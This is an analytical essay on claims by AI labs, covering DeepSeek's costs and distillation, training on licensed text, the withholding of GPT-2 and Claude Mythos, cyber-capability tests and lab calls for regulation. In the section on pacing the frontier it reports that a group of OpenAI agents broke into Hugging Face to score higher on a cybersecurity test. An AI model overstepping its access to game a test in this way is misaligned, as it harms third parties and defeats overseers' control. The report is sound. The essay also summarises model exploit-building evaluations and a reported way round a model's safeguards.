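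DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, slightly above the 79.2% scored by OpenAI's o1. But on a test of factual knowledge, R1 scored 30.1% and o1 scored 47.0%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from China.

The $294,000 figure makes the narrow version of Altman's claim look weaker than the $5.6 million figure does. DeepSeek let anyone download V3's base model, so a team with $10 million no longer had to train its own and could have paid for the computing in R1's reasoning stage about 34 times. But the team would be starting from someone else's foundation model, and Altman's remark was about training foundation models.

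### Whose answers did R1 learn from?

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI began to complain privately that DeepSeek had used *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. In February 2026 it told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs and had found new ways around OpenAI's defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

DeepSeek denies that R1 learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It says that V3's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, but admits that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It has not published the data. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes two outside researchers. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found the denial as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face,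 who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, could not be completely sure, but said other labs' attempts to replicate the work suggested that the method was good enough without OpenAI's examples. Replication can show that DeepSeek didn't need those examples, but not whether it used them.

Others have since made similar accusations. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that American agencies named six Chinese companies in September 2026 and that Anthropic separately accused seven labs, but that neither disclosure included a measure of how much distillation had contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and said distillation is a common practice that American companies also use. Ruberry (2026)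 reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI made a similar accusation in September against Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.

According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, ByteDance forbade its researchers to distil rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. If true, this is some evidence that distillation helps.

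OpenAI has an interest in making the accusation, since it suggests that a rival's success depended on OpenAI's work. But the accusation also undermines Altman's "hopeless" remark. If entrants can catch up cheaply by learning from the leader's outputs, competing with the leader is easier than he suggested, whether or not that method is fair.

### Competing without matching the best

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight release and measured how many days earlier a public closed model had first reached the same score.

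| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December 2026 the best closed model scored 368 on the index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level closed models had reached 93 days earlier. The real gap may be larger, because labs can have better unreleased models. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026) reported in November that new tests by Artificial Analysis, the firm behind Raschka's index, suggested Chinese open models were weaker than people had estimated.

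A company can be three months behind and still win customers. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot had to stop accepting subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that K3 and another open model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. But they say nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. R1 had 10.9 million downloads by September 2025, though downloads don't show what people used it for. If Cloutier and colleagues are right, entrants matched some of OpenAI's test scores about a year and a half before they could threaten its business.

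People at OpenAI have stopped treating these rivals as hopeless. Krywko quotes Dean Ball, by then the company's head of strategic futures, warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could be "a dystopian hellscape". The warning would make little sense if such models could not compete.

None of these entrants is a small team with $10 million. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, more than four times as many as V3. The different versions of Altman's claim therefore have different outcomes:

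| Version of the claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A start-up with $10 million in total cannot train a model that matches the best | Not refuted by DeepSeek or Moonshot, which had far more |
| The final training run of a model close to the best costs more than $10 million | False by December 2024, on DeepSeek's figures |
| A start-up cannot compete with OpenAI in training foundation models | False by July 2026 at the latest |

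An investor in 2023 who heard only the first version would have been right to refuse a team that wanted $10 million to beat GPT-4. An investor who heard the third version would also have refused a team that wanted $500 million, and might have missed the chance to invest in a company like Moonshot.

### "Impossible" without copyrighted material

For its inquiry into large language models, the Lords committee asked companies what options there were for building them without copyrighted data. In evidence dated 5 December 2023, OpenAI (2024) replied that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It explained that copyright covers almost every kind of human expression, including blog posts, forum posts and scraps of software. It wrote that a model trained only on public-domain books and drawings more than a century old might be an interesting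 experiment but would not meet people's needs today.

As an answer to the question asked, this is close to true by definition, because permission to use a text doesn't remove its copyright. An author who publishes an article under a Creative Commons licence lets everyone copy it but usually keeps the copyright, as does a newspaper that sells its archive to an AI company. In its reply, OpenAI went straight from copyrighted text to century-old books and left out modern text that is openly licensed or that a developer has paid to use. Elsewhere in the same answer, OpenAI listed licensed data among its three main sources and mentioned a deal with the Associated Press. The dispute is over whether developers can do without text whose owners have not given permission.

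### The Common Pile

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tried to do without unlicensed copyrighted text. They collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all either in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. The collection includes research papers, software, patents, court decisions, British parliamentary debates and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. They left out sources where they suspected that someone other than the owner had attached the licence, and text generated by models trained on unlicensed data.

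They first compared datasets by training identical small models (1.7 billion parameters) on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on their filtered Common Pile text beat those trained on three other collections of open text on every test. One of the three, Common Corpus, is about as large but contains much less English. The best model overall was trained on FineWeb, a collection of unlicensed web pages, though the Common Pile model did better on tests of scientific and academic knowledge. The Common Pile model did worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because few people publish personal blogs or hobby pages under open licences.

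Kandpal and colleagues then trained two larger models, each with 7 billion parameters. Comma v0.1-1T, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training budget, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half the tests, and by a wide margin on programming. The second, trained on 2 trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2. Those comparison models date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a newer model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both Comma models on most tests.

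So permitted text is good enough to train a competent small model, and OpenAI's description of it as century-old books gave the committee a poor idea of what it contains. The experiment does not show that permitted text can produce a leading model. The larger run took about 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, which is roughly a thirty-fifth of the estimate for DeepSeek's V3. Kandpal and colleagues were also running short of text. They had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens, and V3 used seven times as many.

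### Who gains if developers have to pay

The remaining option is to buy permission. OpenAI maintained that the law did not require permission for training. It expected more partnerships like the one with the Associated Press, but described them as a way to get material it could not otherwise reach and to display more content than copyright law allows without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. The settlement concerned how Anthropic had obtained the books, since the judge had already ruled that training on them was lawful. It shows that a frontier lab can afford to pay a very large sum for text, but not that it could license everything it uses. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote the training data would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages.

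OpenAI gains if governments believe it cannot avoid unlicensed text, because they are then more likely to let it use such text for free. But its interest in holding off rivals may favour a duty to pay. An exception to copyright would help every developer, including the start-ups that Altman called hopeless. If licences cost each developer $1 billion, each would pay about 180 times what DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. Anthropic or OpenAI might manage that, but a new company could not, so a duty to pay could keep entrants out in the way that Salop and Scheffman describe. A lab that mainly wanted to exclude rivals might therefore have told the Lords that licensing was feasible.

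OpenAI's evidence to the Lords is more like the car makers' complaints about pollution limits than like the remark in New Delhi, because OpenAI was resisting a cost that would fall on the whole industry. Publishers and authors had the opposite interest and could be expected to argue that payment was possible, but they did not know how much worse a model would be without their work. The same committee, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, returned to the subject in its March 2026 report, *AI, copyright and the creative industries*.

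### How "leading" protects the claim

The Comma models don't refute OpenAI's statement, because they are not leading models. Almost no experiment could, because a developer who may use any text can also use everything in the Common Pile. With equal money and skill, that developer should do at least as well as one limited to permitted text, and will lead if the extra text helps at all. If the best unrestricted model scores 100 on some test, "you cannot lead without unlicensed text" is true whether the best restricted model scores 99 or 40. A government deciding on an exception needs to know the size of that gap, because at 99 the public would lose almost nothing if developers had to get permission.

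The leading models also keep changing. If someone trains a model as good as GPT-4 on permitted text, OpenAI can reply that GPT-4 no longer leads. That reply would fail if everyone read "today's" as December 2023, because the standard would stay fixed and a later model could meet it. "Frontier" has the same shifting meaning in Altman's second account of what he had meant in India. Even if a given level of ability becomes cheap, the newest level will probably still be expensive.

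Qualifiers like these are often honest. OpenAI had good grounds for saying "leading" instead of claiming that no useful model was possible, and the narrower claim is probably true. Readers go wrong when they accept the narrow claim and then act on the broad one. OpenAI encouraged this mistake by moving from what leading models require to what citizens need, although a model some way behind the best may meet most of those needs.

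The committee could have asked how much worse a model would be without unlicensed text, measured on a named test with a fixed budget. OpenAI was well placed to find out by training two small models that differed only in their data, as Kandpal and colleagues later did. By the rule above, training one of their 1.7-billion-parameter models took about a ten-thousandth of the computing used for V3, or less than $1,000 worth at DeepSeek's prices. The result might not have held for much larger models, and a company facing copyright lawsuits had reasons not to publish it. But OpenAI's evidence contained no such comparison, so the committee had only the company's word that the difference was large enough to matter.

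## AI models held back as too dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

A start-up could test Altman's remark about competing with OpenAI by trying to compete. Outsiders can't so easily test a company's claim that its model is too dangerous to release, because the company is withholding the best evidence. OpenAI made such a claim about GPT-2 in February 2019, and Anthropic made one about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Dario Amodei had a part in both, first as a co-author of the GPT-2 paper and later as the head of Anthropic.

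### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

GPT-2 was an early language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the trained model "due to our concerns about malicious applications", and released a much smaller version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

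Withholding GPT-2 could prevent misuse only while nobody else could build a similar model. Before November, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling had trained a copy of the full model and put it online. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. The team adapted code that another laboratory had published and collected web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The case for withholding the model therefore depended partly on a weak claim that it was hard to replicate.

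When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. One of its research partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Another had found that readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the August version's, at 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10.

OpenAI also had a reason to be cautious even if GPT-2 was not very dangerous. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. A laboratory with that aim might hold back a fairly harmless model for practice, so the decision is weak evidence of how much harm OpenAI expected. Five years later, Willison (2024) quoted a passage in which Clark warned against using imagined future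 risks to justify present policy.

### What Anthropic said Mythos could do

A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is working code that uses it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, published on 7 April 2026, claimed that Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It said the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It warned that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread, and said Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available.

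*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results from Anthropic's own tests, which started from known flaws in the Firefox browser. The company's previous best model produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later named this ability as one of the main reasons for restricting the model.

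Anthropic could not safely publish most of its evidence, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired. Instead, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from documents that change if anyone alters a word. When Anthropic later releases a document, readers can use the hash to check that the company had it in April. Until then, they cannot tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

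Outside experts checked some of the findings. In April, contractors working for Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May, according to Anthropic, six independent security firms had assessed most of a larger set of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved a rating that high. At that rate, the 6,202 flaws that the model rated high or critical in open-source software would include nearly 3,900 serious ones. The claim of "thousands" was therefore right, although the April sample had made the model's ratings look more reliable than they were.

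### Who got access, and who gained

Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were meant to repair their products before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output, five times the price of Anthropic's best public model. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

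Critics saw the decision to hold back Mythos as a sales campaign. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, Altman likened it to building a bomb and then selling people a shelter for $100 million. Anthropic was offering to give away $100 million in credits, though these can win paying customers. Altman runs a direct competitor, so his accusation is weak evidence, but his admission that some of the safety concerns are real deserves more weight.

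The Montreal AI Ethics Institute places Mythos in a tradition of marketing by "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a phrase that the former IBM engineer Gene Amdahl coined in the 1970s to denounce sales tactics that made customers nervous about buying from IBM's competitors. Anthropic, by contrast, was warning about its own product. Such a warning can still be profitable if investors take danger as a sign of a powerful model, or if frightened companies spend more on defence.

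Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, that AI executives also gain politically from fear. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, and the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents. AI executives instead talk about future catastrophe, which draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and suggests that only they can control their systems. Kayser-Bril notes that the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's warning in September 2023, praised voluntary rules in the same speech, and within months pushed to weaken the AI Act. This sequence fits the argument, but the president may have had other reasons for trying to weaken the Act. The article is about the risk of human extinction and does not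 mention Mythos, whereas Anthropic's claim in April was about what Mythos could already do, which outsiders with access could test.

Anthropic lost some sales by withholding the model, but only briefly. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, it released Fable 5 to the public. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the same base model with safeguards that pass risky requests to an older model. A delay that short is weak evidence of danger, since the product may not have been ready. Only a week before the release, Anthropic had written that it did not yet have safeguards robust enough for general release and knew of no other developer that did. Either the safeguards were nearly finished by then or Anthropic had made them sound harder to build than they were.

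Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no US regulator could have made Anthropic hold the model back, so the public depended on the company's judgment. The restriction also left Anthropic to decide which software companies got help first. The Stimson Center worries that such decisions concentrate power in a few firms and agencies, but it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

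### Finding a flaw

Anthropic's announcement combined three abilities that need separate tests: recognising a flaw in a given piece of code, searching a large body of software for flaws, and building an exploit. The best-known challenge, Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, began by testing the first. In it, eight small, cheap models examined the part of the FreeBSD operating system in which Mythos Preview had found one of its showcased flaws. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens.

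Stanislav Fort is the founder of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. AISLE loses business if customers believe they need Anthropic's model, and Fort concluded that the advantage lies in "the system, not the model". But he published the transcripts, so others could check them. Anthropic and AISLE's opposed interests on this point also helped bring out the evidence.

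Fort had given the models only the faulty function, with an explanation of what it did. A reader then gave one of them the repaired function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort repeated the test with six models and published the poor results. Only one of the eight models fully explained a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD, even though Fort's request had hinted at where to look.

The security company Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a harder test, in which five models, including three leading closed ones, received the entire file. AISLE also built a scanner that works on entire files. As Fort, in *System Over Model*, explains, a cheap model first writes notes on each file, then looks for common kinds of flaw, and finally reviews its own findings several times. The results for the FreeBSD flaw were very different:

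| What the models received | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty function, with an explanation | Fort | All 8 models found the flaw |
| The repaired function | Fort | False alarm in 12 of 18 runs |
| The entire file, with a simple request | Semgrep | Correct function as main finding in 2 of 40 runs |
| The entire file, through AISLE's scanner | Fort | Flaw found in 13 of 18 runs |
| The repaired file, through AISLE's scanner | Fort | False alarm about this flaw in 1 of 18 runs |

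Semgrep and AISLE tested different sets of models, but both included OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which put the correct function first in two of Semgrep's eight runs and found the flaw in all three of AISLE's. That supports Fort's view that the surrounding system matters a great deal. Semgrep's failures also don't show that a model can't find the flaw. A model with a 5% chance of finding it in each run would miss it in all eight about 66% of the time, and a cheap model can be run many more times than that. Semgrep has a stake too, since it sells code-scanning tools and reported that models did better when such tools first picked out the code to examine.

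In both companies' file tests, the testers already knew which file held the flaw, so neither test was a full search. AISLE then ran its scanner on about 35,000 files from FreeBSD. It produced hundreds of findings, and Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 most promising. Some were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. The experiments cost under $100 in total. Anthropic spent nearly $20,000 on a thousand runs over OpenBSD, which uncovered the subtle flaw and produced several dozen other findings. Fort did not report finding the OpenBSD flaw with the scanner. Cheap models can therefore find new flaws in a large codebase, but these tests don't show that they can find the ones Mythos Preview found, or that they need as little human checking.

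Results from organisations that used Mythos Preview are mixed. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. On curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. AISLE says its own system later found six more flaws in curl, so there were more for Mythos Preview to find.

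*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But the organisations had also begun spending far more on finding them, partly with free credits from Anthropic. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

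### Building an attack

AISLE did not test whether small models could build a working exploit. Fort asked them only to describe how an attack might work, and none of their answers included the step he considered most creative in Mythos Preview's attack. He acknowledged that this ability might depend more on the most advanced models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no model to sell, tested how well models could carry out cyberattacks. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level security tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with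 16 for the next best model.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* soon reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second simulation that no earlier model had solved. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the first simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. Sceptics took this as proof that Mythos Preview was nothing special, but the institute's first results for Mythos Preview came from an early version.

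Ten attempts each are too few to rank two models. If two equally good models had nine successes between them, one would lead by at least six to three about 37% of the time. Epoch AI therefore combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure the ability to build exploits. It estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

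Some of that evidence is not independent of Anthropic. Epoch names four sets of tests that account for much of the jump. Anthropic created one and supported the development of two others. Only the fourth, the institute's simulations, has no link to the company. Anthropic's support for a test does not mean the test was biased, and the institute's results agree with the rest. Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at building attacks is still the best supported of the three claims.

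None of these tests shows that the model could break into a well-protected company. Nobody defended the simulated networks, the model started with access to them, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

A seven-month lead over the trend also means that other models would probably catch up before the end of 2026. Anthropic similarly said in June that it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Its restriction could at best give defenders a head start, as OpenAI's restriction had in 2019.

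### Many flaws found, few repaired

The value of the head start depends on how many flaws developers repaired in that time. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers of open-source software, who had repaired 75. The true number of repairs may be higher, because Anthropic says maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. Many of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Anthropic had another 827 confirmed serious flaws still to report.

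Companies that repaired their own code moved faster than open-source projects, which usually depend on volunteers. According to Anthropic, companies used one of its public models to repair more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after it released Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers. Defenders could therefore make progress without the restricted model.

These figures cannot settle whether Anthropic's warning was right. They measure repairs rather than attacks, and nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Sceptics point out that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without a catastrophe. This is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it would be stronger if GPT-5.5 had been as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits.

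### The order of 12 June

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government used export controls to forbid any foreign national from using it or Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

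The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. In April, Fort had said much the same about the flaws used to showcase Mythos Preview. Anthropic's positions in April and June are consistent, because it was now defending a model with safeguards and had earlier been describing one without them. But its interest had reversed, since in April it could gain if people thought its technology unusually dangerous, and by June it was losing sales because officials thought so.

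According to the Stimson Center, Amazon had alerted the White House. Amazon was a Glasswing partner and sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it stood to lose revenue if the government acted. That gives its warning some of the weight of a statement against interest, though Amazon also develops its own models.

The order probably had causes besides Anthropic's warnings. The Stimson Center says Mythos turned an administration that had favoured light regulation towards tighter control. But it also mentions an earlier public dispute over the military use of Claude, which raised suspicions that officials were punishing the company. Both models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), so the withdrawal lasted 19 days.

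The order does not make Anthropic's April warning more credible. The government had never before withdrawn a commercial AI model in this way, and a consequence that the company did not foresee could not have deterred it from exaggerating. Since June, every frontier lab has known that alarm about its own model can get that model taken off the market, so the same warning from a lab now would be better evidence of danger than it was in April.

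## AI labs that ask for regulation and delay their own training

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview on its own initiative. Frontier labs have also asked governments to restrict the whole industry, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model. Asking for a rule costs a company almost nothing, so the request is informative mainly when the rule would hurt the company making it. A delay can be expensive, but it supports a claim of danger only if it would have cost the company more if the claim were false.

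### Licences, fear and start-ups

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate subcommittee that he would set up an agency that would license AI development above a certain scale of capabilities and could withdraw the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Stigler thought licensing was the most effective way for an industry to control entry, and OpenAI led the market with ChatGPT. But Altman also told the senators that new rules should not slow down small companies, researchers or open-source projects.

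In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be "disastrous". OpenAI faced more competitors by then, including DeepSeek, so if it had wanted licences in 2023 to keep competitors out, it should have wanted them even more in 2025. Altman's reversal is some evidence that this was not the motive for his 2023 request. It also shows that the request had committed him to little.

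In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, made the best-known accusation against Anthropic, that it was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay by Jack Clark, who had been OpenAI's policy director when it withheld GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic. Clark compared people facing AI to a child frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom, but wrote that this time the creatures are real and people should admit it. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

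Sacks's best argument is that if many states write their own AI laws, the fixed cost of compliance will favor large labs, which can hire lawyers for all of them, over start-ups, which cannot. Clark called Sacks's attack perplexing, and a week later Amodei answered that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. That is a good answer for start-ups that buy access to Claude, but not for the few that want to train a competing model.

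### Which companies the thresholds cover

California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, became law two weeks before Sacks's post. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers covered by the law must still publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents.

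Sacks's charge is weak as a description of SB 53, because a start-up could have trained a model about as good as GPT-4o without coming under the law. DeepSeek's V3, which is about that good, took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a thirtieth of California's threshold.

Anthropic went further in its next proposal, asking Congress in June for mandatory independent testing and for legal authority to block or delay dangerous models, Quartz (2026) reported. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, and the spending test would cover a well-funded entrant before it had earned anything.

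Sacks's argument is stronger against this sequence than against SB 53 alone, because one law can become the starting point for a stricter one. But V3 would also have stayed below the new threshold, and few people would call a company with a billion-dollar research budget a small start-up. The burden would fall on Anthropic and a few large rivals, and a fixed cost would still burden the smallest of them most.

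Anthropic has not always wanted the stricter version of a bill. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) describes how the company backed an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, only after revisions that it had influenced. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that he was not certain. A company that wanted the highest possible barrier would have had no reason to hesitate, though one that wanted rules matching its existing practices might.

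### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. The first was *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better ones, which he said had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

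The incident happened at Anthropic's main rival, which made it convenient evidence for Amodei, but he added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. OpenAI's reaction is better evidence that the break-in was serious, because Altman had strong commercial reasons to play it down. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training and that the industry might have to pace development. This does not confirm the forecast about the internet, which assumes that abilities will grow quickly while the models' behaviour does not improve. The forecast will also be hard to refute if nothing happens by September 2027, because its wording is only that a group "could be capable" of such an attack.

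Amodei had not always favoured a slowdown. He wrote that it made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Others can examine that reason. But Anthropic's market position had also changed. Karpf describes it as outcompeting OpenAI by September 2026, and a leading company has more to gain from a slowdown that applies to everyone. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". As with DuPont in 1988, the evidence and the company's interest moved in the same direction, so we can't tell from the timing which of them mattered.

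### Who would pay for the five principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a federal law with five principles. Their cost would probably fall on different companies.

| Principle | Who would probably bear most of the cost |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments when training or internal use of a new frontier model begins | Companies with many new models or few safety staff |
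| Mandatory testing by the government or licensed third parties | Smaller frontier companies, relative to their revenue |
| Embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee | Companies that have not yet let them in, so some rivals more than Anthropic |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much better model may help improve later ones | Companies whose research relies most on their own best models, probably including Anthropic |
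| No training or deployment above certain capability levels without matching safety and security | The most advanced labs first, and open-weight developers if the rule required them to keep weights secret |

Karpf argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would make rivals adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. The congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' interviews described the same advantage. Karpf's argument fits the third principle well but not the fourth and fifth, which would restrict the leading company's research as much as anyone's.

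Two other proposals in the November essay would burden Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. A company seeking protection from competitors and lawsuits would probably ask for one national rule and legal protection for anyone who follows it. The liability passage partly answers Karpf's complaint in September that Amodei wanted industry-shaped rules when the government could hold companies liable for harm. However, different rules in each state would burden smaller rivals more than Anthropic, as Sacks feared.

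In November, Amodei also asked for the government to be able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Anthropic had lost 19 days of sales to such an order in June, so it knew how a block could hurt its business. That makes this request better evidence of sincerity than anything the company said before June. But the request was not entirely against Anthropic's interest, because Amodei wanted a well-defined process that would avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which would be better for the company than another order like the one in June.

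### A law that would hurt the asker

On the day the September essay appeared, Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, responded with *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026). He argues that any rule for frontier models will end in regulatory capture, because only the labs understand the details well enough to write it and only large companies can keep up as it grows more complex. As a test, he asked Amodei to call instead for a law that would require real sacrifice, under which any model a company offers to the public must have open weights. Under that law, Anthropic would have to publish Fable's weights on the day of release.

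Gold is right to ask for a statement against interest, but his law is a poor way to get one. Amodei holds that open weights potentially carry a higher risk because nobody can withdraw them. He will refuse to support the law whether he believes this or only wants to protect Anthropic's profits, so we can't infer his motive from a refusal. The law might slow development, since investors would pay less for models that anyone can copy, but someone worried about misuse would still have an honest reason to oppose it.

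A fairer test would be whether Anthropic supports a rule that hurts it and follows from its own warnings, such as a waiting period that is longest for the company with the best model. Amodei's position on liability comes closer to passing this test than anything else he has asked for.

Gold also credits Amodei with past sacrifices, but some are stronger evidence than others. Leaving OpenAI to start a new company was risky, but it made him very rich. Export controls on chips shrink Anthropic's market but also hold back its Chinese competitors. The $1.5 billion settlement with authors ended a lawsuit that Anthropic might have lost.

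### Four ways for a signal to cost something

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts the costs that can make a statement about AI credible into four kinds:

- *Tying hands* means making a public promise that will be embarrassing or costly to break.
- *Sunk costs* are paid at the start and cannot be recovered, as when a company builds a testing facility.
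- *Installment costs* are paid over time, as when a company agrees to continuing checks on how it uses its chips.
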